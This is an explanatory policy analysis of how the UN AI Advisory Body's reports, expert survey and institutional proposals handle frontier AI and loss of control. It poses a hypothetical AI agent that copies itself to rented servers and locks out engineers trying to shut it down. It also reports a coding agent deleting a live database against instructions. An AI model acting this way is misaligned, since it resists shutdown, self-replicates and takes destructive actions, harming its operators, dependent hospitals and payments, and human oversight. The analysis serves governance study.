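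"Loss of human autonomy" comes between surveillance and AI-assisted targeting in a list of threats to personal dignity. In that context, autonomy usually means a person's ability to run their own life. Box 6, on AI's effects on society, supports that reading. In it, the members named "loss of human agency" as one possible result of endless personalised video and AI companions trained on an individual's data.

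Loss of autonomy overlaps with some catastrophic worries. Some researchers expect people to lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another until they can't take them back. In box 4 the UN AI Advisory Body listed loss of autonomy as a risk to individuals, even though in box 6 it criticised existing governance frameworks for prioritising such risks over risks to society as a whole. Neither box describes a sudden loss of control, in which a system resists its operators' attempts to correct it.

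### A loss-of-control case

Suppose a cloud computing company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to keep its customers' services running in 40 countries. The agent can rent servers, move data and change access permissions. Engineers notice changes that nobody approved and try to shut the agent down. The agent treats the shutdown as an interruption it must prevent. It has already copied itself to servers it rented elsewhere, and it locks the engineers out. Hospitals lose their patient records, card payments fail, and an electricity company can no longer monitor its own network.

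Almost every part of box 4 would apply. Patients' health and safety come under individuals, and security and trust in institutions come under politics and society. The economic heading covers dependence on a single technology, the failure of critical infrastructure, and perhaps the overuse of AI. The extra servers would also use electricity, which comes under the environment.

The approach does help officials here, especially if they ask the questions in advance. A hospital with paper records and trained staff could keep treating patients, while a clinic that had moved everything online could not. Some governments would reach the company's engineers within minutes, but others might find that it has no office in their country and nobody answers the phone. Officials could also ask who should be accountable: the company, the customers who had no fallback, or the regulators who let one supplier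 become so important.

The table describes the consequences of the failure but leaves out its cause. A regulator who worked through the entries would have no particular reason to ask whether the agent could copy itself or whether the company had tested the shutdown procedure, though asking those questions might have prevented the incident.

Box 4 also has no measure of likelihood, scale or permanence. A single event appears under perhaps ten entries and looks like an ordinary disruption in each. That is roughly right if the engineers regain control within a day, but the table does not show that never regaining it would be a fundamentally worse kind of outcome.

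In that second case, the only answer to who is at risk is everyone. Some experts wrote "everyone" when the Advisory Body asked them in its survey which groups they worried about. Looking at vulnerability can still show who would suffer first, but, like human rights law, it provides no way to weigh an unlikely disaster for everybody against a certain harm to a few. Box 4 omits future generations, although the members warned in their conclusion against passing risks on to them.

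### What can be said for starting from vulnerability

A defender of the approach could reply that people are never equally exposed, even to a disaster that reaches every country. Covid-19 spread worldwide, but a person's chance of dying from it depended heavily on age, housing, work and access to vaccines. A government that understands these differences can protect people without knowing which virus will come next.

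Manual fallbacks, spare suppliers and working emergency contacts would help against a runaway agent, as they would against a cyberattack or a solar storm. In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body spoke of confronting "known, unknown, and as yet unknowable harms". A hospital can prepare to work without its computers even if nobody can list every hazard that might disable them.

There is also the practical reply that a report for the whole UN membership needed to give governments without frontier laboratories something to do. Only a few governments have such laboratories in their territory, and a detailed account of dangerous model behaviour might offer the rest little they could act on, whereas they can all look at what their own hospitals and banks depend on.

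The members wanted the scientific panel to survey AI capabilities as well as risks, and they didn't claim that a focus on vulnerability should replace technical study. In box 10 they wrote that a comprehensive approach to safety involves understanding what advanced models can do, setting standards for safe design, and evaluating both the systems and their wider effects.

These replies are persuasive for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but much less so for a permanent loss of control, because resilience only helps if recovery is possible. Preventing that outcome means influencing developers before they release a system, or even before they finish training it, which requires someone to know which behaviour is dangerous. The vulnerability-based approach therefore needs a second method, so it matters how much the final report says about frontier systems elsewhere.

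### The final report's passages on frontier AI

Leaving aside military uses and the closing discussion of an international agency, the UN AI Advisory Body dealt with frontier capability in these places:

| Subject | Location | What the members wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of understanding | Paragraphs viii and 42, and similarly 33 | Nobody understands AI's inner workings enough to "fully control its outputs" or predict how it will evolve |
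| Agents | Paragraphs 23 and 33 | Some experts expected developers to deploy agentic systems in 2025 |
| Red lines | Footnote 14 | Enforcement would need worldwide support and monitoring |
| Open release | Paragraph 108 | A workshop could discuss what limits, if any, should apply to open-source versions of the most advanced AI |
| Prohibitions | Footnote 30 | Participants in the dialogue could debate a ban on developing uncontainable or uncontrollable systems |
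| Safety evaluation | Box 10 | Safety work involves understanding the capabilities of advanced models |
| Breakthroughs | Paragraph 189 | Technical breakthroughs will very probably change the range of models dramatically |
| Risk thresholds | Box 15 | These, with safety frameworks, are an initial priority for the policy dialogue |
| Extinction | Paragraphs lxiv and 190 | The members had spoken with people who feared it |
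| Near-term focus | Paragraphs lxv and 191 | The report concentrates on near-term opportunities and risks |

Ten subjects is a fair number, but most of the passages are only a sentence or two long, and the final report has 219 numbered paragraphs and another 71 in the executive summary. Much of this material is repeated because the summary restates the main text.

The remark about control is the most prominently placed. It appears near the beginning of the summary and again in the main argument for global governance, a need the members called "irrefutable". It is a very useful premise for someone worried about catastrophe, but the members did little with it. They next complained that decision makers are not accountable for systems they don't understand, then turned to effects that cross borders. They did not ask whether developers should keep building systems they can't fully control.

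The most far-reaching idea, a legal ban on some kinds of AI research, is in footnote 30. The footnote belongs to a list of possible workshop topics and mentions the ban only as an example of what participants might debate. It also suggests requiring all AI systems to be transparent enough for people to trace their effects to a legally responsible person or organisation.

Footnote 14 begins an argument about enforcement. The members observed that any given system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced ones, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive. They insisted that a red line would need support from everyone, even though high costs limit the number of developers at the frontier and might seem to make an agreement among a few countries enough. They didn't explain why, but presumably falling costs would soon put a forbidden capability within reach of many more people.

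Box 15 may be the most important of these passages in practice. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might promise to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A safety framework is the document that sets out such promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had agreed to publish such frameworks. The members named the subject as an initial priority, which gave a concern of those focused on catastrophic risk an early place on the dialogue's agenda. Still, box 15 only lists possible tasks for an office that did not yet exist.

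#### Extinction and the near-term focus

The interim report discussed the danger of uncontrollable AI in its chapter on risks. The final report's risk chapter has no counterpart to the interim report's sentence about an existential threat, and the report mentions extinction only in its discussion of institutional models, as a view that members of the UN AI Advisory Body heard during their consultations. Footnote 8 of the summary links to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which several members of the body had signed. The footnote contains only the word "See" and a web address, so a reader who doesn't follow the link won't learn who signed the statement. The main text doesn't have this footnote.

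The members also treated hopes and fears about AI as opposite exaggerations. They began by observing that discussions of AI "often resolve into extremes", then set people who expect boundless benefits beside people who fear division, unemployment and even extinction. In the summary they added that they did not know which future was more likely. But most people who worry about extinction don't predict it. They think that even a small chance justifies precautions, and they can hold that view while expecting AI to do a great deal of good.

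After this passage, the members explained that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science". They did not define "near-term", but they surveyed experts about the next 18 months and designed the AI office around what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

There are good reasons for this focus, since governments that distrust each other may agree more easily about harms they can already observe, and a UN report full of speculation might have persuaded nobody. But near-term risk and frontier risk overlap. The members reported that some experts expected agents in 2025, within their survey's horizon, and developers did release several general-purpose agents that year.

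The appeal to science also doesn't settle the question, because scientists can study a danger while disagreeing about how likely it is, and the members had argued in the interim report that uncertainty should not prevent action. They gave no reason for dropping the earlier sentence. Some members may have objected to it, or it may have been lost when they shortened the chapter. Its removal turned loss of control from a present concern into a possible reason for stronger institutions later, which is how paragraphs 194 to 210 treat it when discussing an agency.

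None of the seven mandates names frontier AI or loss of control, while two mention human rights and a third calls for "rights-based" accountability. Two of the mandates would still cover a runaway system, because the scientific panel could issue special reports on new risks and states could use the dialogue to share incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. In this respect, the proposed institutions were better equipped for frontier risk than the final report's wording suggests.

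### Comparison with Bletchley and the 2024 scientific report

Other international documents from the same months gave frontier risk far more prominence. The Bletchley Declaration came out of an AI safety summit that the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023, a few days after the Advisory Body first met. In it, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They explicitly mentioned problems of control and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that human rights, fairness and privacy needed attention, but the programme of work they agreed on was about frontier risk.

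The final UN report nearly reverses the declaration's emphasis. Human rights are a foundation for everything in the report, and frontier risk is one subject among many. Neither document created a regulator, so they differ more in priorities than in power.

Membership explains part of this. The UN AI Advisory Body counted the Bletchley Declaration among the seven initiatives outside the UN that most countries had not joined. It also noted that participation was unsteady, since Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later. Members of the advisory body who wanted to show what the UN could add had reason to stress the concerns of countries that had not attended.

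The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The interim edition appeared in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) sorted risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks" such as effects on the labour market. It also covered factors that worsen several of these risks at once. Like the Advisory Body, Bengio regarded knowledge of the subject as unsettled. He responded by publishing a snapshot and promising a fuller edition, which is a reasonable answer to the "fool's errand" objection.

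Loss of control has its own section there, about three pages long, under malfunctions. It follows sections on products that don't work as they should and on bias. One classification can therefore include both a hiring program that discriminates and a system that nobody can stop, without treating either as a distraction from the other.

The Bengio report also said more about the disagreement over loss of control. Its summary says researchers disagree about how likely society is to lose control of general-purpose AI because they have different expectations about the speed of progress, the steps society will take, and how well those steps will work. The UN's interim report had mentioned only that there were debates. The Bengio report also has a long chapter on technical ways to reduce risk, including methods for training more trustworthy models and monitoring them in use. Box 4 lists possible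 victims, which doesn't show engineers what to change.

However, human rights do not appear in the review's chapter or section headings. The review has sections on bias, privacy and copyright, but classifies them as kinds of problems that AI can cause. The UN reports are more useful for finding out which right is at stake and what a government owes the person affected.

Six people contributed to both projects. Zeng Yi, Hiroaki Kitano and Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, were on Bengio's expert panel, while Andreas Krause, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake were senior advisers. The difference in emphasis therefore probably comes partly from the two assignments. Bengio's team covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. The Advisory Body had to cover every kind of AI, including its benefits for poorer countries, and it recommended that the UN's scientific panel build on Bengio's work.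 Its broad assignment is a good explanation for why frontier risk takes up little space in the final report, but not for why the risk chapter lost its sentence on existential danger, because the members had written the interim report under the same terms of reference.

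## What did the body's survey of 348 experts find about loss of control?

In May 2024, 348 AI experts rated their concern about 14 possible harms for a survey that the body's members had commissioned. The harm that included loss of control came 13th, which matched the final report's focus on near-term risks. Non-Western experts worried about this harm more than Western experts did. The questions covered only the next 18 months and did not separate how likely a harm was from how bad it would be, so the ranking is a poor guide to how much attention loss of control deserves.

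### Who took part and what they rated

The UN technology envoy's office ran the survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024. It first invited people from its own networks and the Advisory Body's, including participants in the deep dives. It then kept adding experts through referrals and regional networks, especially experts from regions often missing from discussions of AI. The respondents came from 68 countries and answered in a personal capacity.

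Half of the experts, 175, were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group, a UN voting bloc that covers western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The other 173 were 67 from Africa, 63 from the Asia-Pacific region, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from eastern Europe. Women made up about 45% of each half, so gender is unlikely to explain a difference between the halves.

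Respondents rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of the 14 harms would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. Loss of control was an example under item e, "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", along with deceptive or manipulative actions by AI agents. Item f covered unintended interactions among several AI systems, such as trading programs that crash a market. Autonomous weapons came under a separate item on armed conflict.

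Respondents also rated their overall concern about harm from AI, and 71% were concerned or very concerned. Half said their concern had grown in the previous three months, and almost nobody said it had fallen.

### The ranking

The percentages below combine the "concerned" and "very concerned" answers in figure 2 of the final report. The averages come from the detailed results that the UN AI Advisory Body published in annex E.

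| Item | Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| b | State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| h | Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| a | Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| l | Discrimination and disenfranchisement | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
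| c | State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| m | Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| d | Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| k | Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| n | Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| i | Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| g | Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
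| e | Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| f | Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

(The letters follow figure 2. Paragraph 22 of the report labels inequality as l and discrimination as i, but its percentages are correct.)

Most of the harms near the top either involve people using AI to hurt or exploit others or were already visible in 2024. Items e and f were the only two that worried fewer than half of the respondents. They were also the only two in which an AI system's own actions cause harm that nobody intended.

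Still, 42% is a large minority, and opinions on item e varied widely. About 16% of respondents were very concerned, 26% were concerned and 26% were somewhat concerned, while roughly a third were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. An average near the middle of the scale can therefore hide strong disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The UN answers don't split as clearly into two groups, but respondents may have had equally different systems in mind.

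In paragraph 23, the members linked these two items to AI agents. They reported that one in six of those very concerned about unintended harms expected agents to be among the most surprising or significant influences on AI risk by 2025. About 56 people were very concerned about item e and about 38 about item f, with an unknown overlap, so one in six would be between 9 and 16 people. But they were answering an open question about emerging trends, so others may have expected agents without mentioning them.

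### Is loss of control a rich-country worry?

According to a common view, existential risk from AI is mainly a Western concern, while people elsewhere have more immediate problems. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026), for example, lists superintelligent AI among typical Western worries, but for Africa it emphasises inequality and the loss of low-skilled jobs.

The UN survey does not fit this pattern. Respondents from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous actions 3.28 on average, while Western respondents rated them 2.95, the lowest of all 14 harms. This regional gap was the survey's second largest, slightly smaller than the one for inaccurate information in critical fields, such as a wrong medical diagnosis.

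The averages were almost the same in Africa (3.32), Latin America and the Caribbean (3.33) and the Asia-Pacific region (3.31), so a few wealthy countries outside the group, such as Japan and Singapore, can't explain the gap. Eastern Europe's average was lower, at 2.85, but it is based on only 13 people, too few to tell us much.

Non-Western respondents gave higher ratings to 12 of the 14 harms, and their ratings averaged 0.13 points higher across the whole list. This general tendency accounts for part of the gap on autonomous actions, but that gap is a third of a point, about 0.2 points more than one would expect from the tendency alone. The annex gives no margins of error. Based on the spread of answers, the margin on this gap would be roughly 0.27 points either way if the respondents had been a random sample. The gap is therefore probably real among people like these, though its exact size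 is uncertain.

Outside the West, loss of control still ranked only 13th of 14, and respondents worried more about jobs, discrimination and armed conflict. The common view is therefore partly right about priorities, but wrong to suggest that only Westerners take the danger seriously. Item e could also be read to include risks that aren't existential. A respondent in Nairobi, for example, might have been thinking of a bank's automated agent freezing accounts by mistake, with nobody in the country able to correct it. If so, greater concern would make sense in places that depend on systems built and run elsewhere.

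Another UN survey from the same months had broadly similar results. For the *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), more than 1,100 people in governments, companies, civil society and universities rated 28 global risks. AI and other frontier technologies were among the ten most important risks in eastern and south-eastern Asia and in North Africa and western Asia, but not in Europe and North America, sub-Saharan Africa, or Latin America. The definition that respondents saw named inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, but not loss of control, so the survey is evidence only about AI risk in general.

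The members noted the regional gap in an annex caption but left it out of the main text. Including it there would have supported their argument for inclusive representation, because the gap suggests that a panel drawn mainly from Western countries might underrate loss of control.

### Gender and technical expertise

Women rated all 14 harms higher than men did. For unintended autonomous actions, women's average rating was 3.26 and men's was 3.01. That gap of 0.25 points is smaller than the average gender gap of 0.35 across the list, and much smaller than the gaps on human rights violations (0.63) and discrimination (0.60). Women in the survey were therefore more concerned than men about loss of control, but it did not stand out more for them relative to the other harms.

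Technical experience made little difference to how concerned respondents were. The survey separated the 127 people with expertise in training or developing AI from the 221 without it. The technical group was slightly less concerned about most harms, but its average never differed from that of all respondents by more than 0.19 points. On overall concern, the technical group averaged 3.95 and the rest 4.00.

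This result gives little support to the claim that the people who build AI systems know something frightening, or to the opposite claim that only people who don't understand the technology are afraid of it. But it may only mean that a UN office's contacts resemble each other whatever their training, since a programmer who attends UN consultations on AI is probably not typical of programmers.

### What the survey could not measure

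The UN AI Advisory Body called the respondents a "strong, balanced global sample". They were balanced by region and gender, but they weren't a random sample of AI experts. The body's members and the envoy's office already knew many of them, and early respondents suggested others. No deep dive had frontier AI in its title, so the invitation list may have included relatively few people who work on it. The annex doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't work out how many declined to answer.

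A different group might well have produced a different order. This problem is smaller for the regional comparison, since the office recruited both halves in broadly similar ways, but it is still present. For instance, 38 of the 173 non-Western nationals were living in Western countries.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because "concern" that a harm will become "more serious and/or widespread" combines the harm's likelihood, its severity and how fast it is growing. One expert might give loss of control a 2 because it seemed unlikely, another because it seemed likely but easy to fix, and a third because it seemed a terrible danger that would arrive after 2025.

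An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 100 experts compare fraud using cloned voices with an AI agent that its operators can't stop:

| Invented figures | Voice-cloning fraud | Runaway agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who are concerned or very concerned | 80 | 40 |
| Chance of happening within 18 months | 90% | 1% |
| Loss if it happens | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | $0.9 billion | $2 billion |

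Twice as many experts worry about the fraud, which is reasonable because it will almost certainly happen. But the expected loss from the runaway agent is more than twice as large. The two losses would be equal if the agent had a 0.45% chance of escaping, so the right priority depends on whether the actual chance is higher or lower than that, which a five-point scale of concern doesn't measure.

Which risk ranks higher also depends on the period considered, even if the experts' views stay the same. Suppose the agents of the next 18 months are too weak to escape for long, so the chance is only 0.1%. The expected loss is then $0.2 billion, and the fraud is the greater problem. Over ten years, with more capable agents, the chance might be 5% and the expected loss $10 billion, compared with about $6 billion from fraud continuing at the same rate.

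Such calculations are only as good as the guesses behind them. Nobody has a record of past runaway agents from which to estimate a 1% chance, and anyone can make a rare disaster look more important by imagining a larger loss. Asking about concern avoids false precision, but the envoy's office could still have asked about likelihood and severity in words or on separate scales. The UN's own survey of global risks did this in the same spring, when respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and, separately, how severe the impact would be.

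That survey also gives some idea of what an 18-month limit leaves out. Asked when AI and frontier technologies would do significant harm to a large part of humanity, 42% of respondents chose 2025 to 2031, a higher share than for any other risk in that period. The Pulse Check covered less than the first year of that period.

### Surveys with longer horizons

AI risk generally looks more serious in several later surveys that asked about longer periods. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* offers the clearest comparison because it asked the same group of more than 1,300 experts about different periods. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years but 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. This category includes effects on jobs and society as well as security, so the rise isn't evidence about loss of control specifically, but it shows how much the time horizon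 alone can change a ranking.

The wording of a question can also have a large effect on survey results. When the World Economic Forum asked the experts to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI ranked 8th, although only 4% chose it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to asking the questions the UN survey had left out. They consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025, as the UN survey's 18-month period was ending. Two members of the Advisory Body, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Jimena Viveros Álvarez, contributed. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.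 Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale.

If governments and companies took no additional precautions, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack skills or the ability to copy itself. They gave about a 17% chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, which is closer to loss of control, and a 9% chance if practical precautions were taken.

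False or misleading information that AI spreads by accident was among the five risks, out of 24, with the highest average severity, unlike AI pursuing its own goals. But the experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, lower than for AI pursuing its own goals. As in the invented example, a harm that is almost certain to be fairly serious can have a higher average severity than one that is usually milder but more often disastrous. The experts' main concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI came 8th when they chose their three main concerns but 20th by severity.

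These percentages may be too high, because experts rated only risks within their own fields and people who study a danger may overestimate it. The $100 billion threshold is also far below what most people mean by an existential catastrophe. The sample was less global than the UN's, with 79% of those who gave a region coming from Europe or North America and only two people from Africa. This survey is better evidence on severity than the UN's, but we can't use it to determine whether the UN's regional gap still existed in 2025.

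Other recent estimates are lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. That is lower than the 21.5% that the experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave for dangerous capabilities alone over almost the same period, even though the 16% covers all AI causes and a much lower death threshold.

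The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progressed slowly, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it progressed rapidly, the figures were 1% and 10%. Most of the risk in both cases comes after 2030, so an expert who held these views in May 2024 could have told the UN, without contradiction, that loss of control was a minor concern for the next 18 months and a major one for the century.

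### What had happened by November 2025

The UN survey covered the period up to November 2025, and the small group of respondents correctly expected AI agents to be on the market by then. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser by itself, in January 2025, and a more general agent inside ChatGPT that July. Other companies sold agents that wrote and ran software. These systems still made many mistakes.

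Adoption also sped up, as 89% of respondents had predicted. OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The 74% who expected faster technical change were probably right too, although the survey didn't define a measure of it. Developers released a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

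The ratings of harm are harder to check, because a person can be concerned about something without predicting it. Some evidence supports the worry about criminals. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, though that total includes crimes committed without AI. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. This was deliberate misuse, which respondents had rated as a much greater concern than unintended autonomous action.

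The publicly known cases of unintended actions were small. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing, though he later recovered the data. The respondents who were not very worried about loss of control before November 2025 were therefore broadly right about that period. The more serious incidents with agents came in 2026.

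## Why did the body not recommend an international AI agency, and what would have changed its mind?

The members gave three reasons for not recommending an international AI agency in 2024. There was no treaty for it to enforce, nobody had made the case for giving it strong powers, and governments did not want to pay for it. They left the idea open and named three developments that might justify returning to it. By late 2026 the first, the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, had arrived on any ordinary reading. The other two are worded so loosely that people could argue indefinitely about whether they have happened. All three concern danger, but the main obstacle to an agency was probably political.

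### Seven functions, from soft to hard

In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body put off choosing institutions and first listed the work they would have to do. It ranked seven functions by "hardness", which seems to mean how much authority over governments and companies each would need.

| Function, softest first | What it would involve | Closest proposal in the final report |
|---|---|---|
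| 1. Horizon-scanning and scientific consensus | Expert assessments, perhaps every six months, of where AI is heading | Scientific panel |
| 2. Compatible rules, aligned with international norms | A global framework, endorsed at the UN, to make national rules fit together | Policy dialogue |
| 3. Standards, safety and risk management | Common standards and links between national AI safety institutes | Standards exchange |
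| 4. Help with development and use | Liability rules and cross-border testing of models | Data framework, in part |
| 5. Collaboration on data, computing power and talent | Shared resources, especially for poorer countries | Capacity network and global fund |
| 6. Reporting and peer review | Monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses | Voluntary incident-sharing in the policy dialogue |
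| 7. Norms, compliance and accountability | Binding rules where necessary, and checks that states follow them | None |

The report does not match its recommendations to the functions, so the last column is an inference from the mandates. The recommendations cover the first five functions reasonably well, address the sixth only in a clause about voluntary reports, and propose nothing for the seventh.

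The advisory body had been more ambitious in its interim report of December 2023. It wanted new "supervisory functions" and a new organisation to perform them, and it could not rule out a need for binding rules and enforcement worldwide. It thought that research and regular meetings could begin within a year, but that negotiating norms would take two to three years and enforcement about three. Even if governments had started at once, an enforcement body would not have been ready until around the end of 2026.

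### Why the members stopped at the softer functions

The treaty argument came from people who commented on the interim report. They said states would have to accept treaty obligations before anyone set up institutions to monitor and enforce them. An inspector needs a legal right to enter a data centre and a rule to check compliance with, and in 2024 no worldwide agreement on AI provided either.

The history of other institutions only partly supports this order of events. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the source of most of its present inspection duties. The members also praised two financial bodies that get countries to comply without a treaty. The argument is therefore good against an inspectorate with enforcement powers, but weaker against a body that collects incident reports and reviews each country's safety rules.

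The members also wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers. Their terms of reference had invited them to describe such an agency in detail, so this was partly a gap in their own work. They eventually listed possible functions, but said little about form and gave no timetable or cost estimate.

Still, the body's members had grounds for doubt. The experts they surveyed had ranked unintended autonomous actions near the bottom of their concerns. Commenters had also questioned the case for policing AI "as a technology" rather than AI in medicine or aviation. In its feedback on the body's interim report, the US government similarly argued that risks depend on context, so the UN's food agency should deal with AI in food security and its weather agency with AI in forecasting.

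That works for most uses of AI, but not for a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control, because the danger can arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model. No existing UN agency supervises the training of such systems.

The decisive reason was probably that member states did not want "an expensive new organization". The US government said that international discussion of AI should not necessarily centre on the UN. It also asked the body's members to make clear that they were offering expert analysis and not recommending action in upcoming UN negotiations. Most frontier developers are American, so an agency that the United States refused to join would have had few important systems to inspect. The body's members could hardly ignore this, but it suggests only that an agency was unachievable in 2024, without showing that it was unnecessary.

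In their conclusion, the members admitted they had hesitated between feasible and ambitious proposals, and wrote that they had "resolved to do both". On the agency, they chose the feasible option and instead recommended an AI office that could use existing funding arrangements, which suited their focus on the near term.

### What the members learned from older institutions

For the interim report, the members reviewed eleven existing institutions and decided that none could be an exact model. They revisited the main analogies in the final report, and in box 16 advised readers to look for useful functions instead of arguing about which institution suits AI best.

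#### Nuclear energy

The IAEA depends on a bargain in which countries get help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and in return accept checks that they are not building weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the agency backs with inspections, monitoring and the threat of Security Council action.

The members thought the nuclear analogy had clear limits. Nuclear programmes need specific materials that are found only in some places, and states control much of the supply. AI has a very wide range of uses, and both companies and states have its most powerful forms. The members also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

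This argument is convincing for AI in general but less so for frontier AI. Elsewhere in the final report, the members observed that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive, that two countries had half of the world's largest data centres, and that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. Training a frontier model therefore takes equipment that is scarce, expensive and hard to hide, much as enriching uranium does.

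Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on this similarity in their proposal for an agreement to prevent premature superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

The comparison with uranium fails once a model has been trained. Anyone who obtains the model can copy it like any other file, so even if an agency could control who makes such models, it could not control who has them.

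#### Chemical and biological weapons

The members used the regulation of chemical weapons as a precedent for controls that grow stronger over time, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The precedent isn't encouraging, since the process took 94 years and armies killed tens of thousands of people with gas during the First World War.

A quicker example came from biology, where scientists agreed in 1975 on limits for gene-splicing experiments. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required stronger containment, and those that no laboratory could safely contain were effectively ruled out. The members also cited restrictions on human cloning as the kind of red line that AI research might one day need.

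#### Aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization set standards that national regulators apply. An aircraft can fly from New York to Geneva without a new safety audit on arrival because each country accepts the other's checks. Countries that don't meet the standards risk losing access to foreign markets.

The members thought AI differed from aircraft and ships, which are mature technologies, have civilian and military versions that are easy to tell apart, and already have a network of national regulators. The last difference may not be permanent. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding AI regulation in the United States modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. If several countries created such regulators, an international body could coordinate them much as the aviation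 organisation does.

Finance interested the members because it has effective watchdogs that governments set up without a treaty. The G7, a group of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force's members review each other's laws, and a bad review can damage a country's reputation with banks and investors. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 established in 2009, looks for dangers to the whole financial system. Of the institutions in box 16, these two seem the easiest to imitate, since a few governments could start without waiting for the rest. But a country that has frontier laboratories and believes it is in a race might care little about its reputation.

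#### CERN and the climate panel

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money, equipment and scientists from many countries. The members preferred a "distributed" version for AI, because AI research doesn't need a single giant machine. This idea influenced their proposal for a capacity network. They also suggested that shared research could one day be part of a bargain like the IAEA's, in which countries that accepted red lines would receive some of the benefits of AI.

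The body's members thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed that governments need a shared understanding of a problem before they can agree on a response. The US government disputed the comparison, arguing that the climate panel began with a body of evidence and some agreement among scientists, whereas AI researchers disagree even about what evidence would support a claim about AI's future. This objection is awkward for the members' wider plan, since they expected a scientific panel to help governments decide when AI had become dangerous enough to need an agency.

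### What a future agency would do

In paragraph 209, the UN AI Advisory Body listed functions that an agency could have if governments ever wanted one:

- developing standards and norms for AI safety
- monitoring systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law
- investigating reports of incidents or misuse, and reporting serious breaches
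- verifying compliance with international obligations
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after AI safety incidents
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses of AI

These are mostly the sixth and seventh functions of the interim report. Paragraph 195 mentions an institution with enforcement powers, but the list includes no power to license developers, stop a training run or impose penalties. Like the IAEA, the agency would mainly investigate and report, leaving states to act on its findings.

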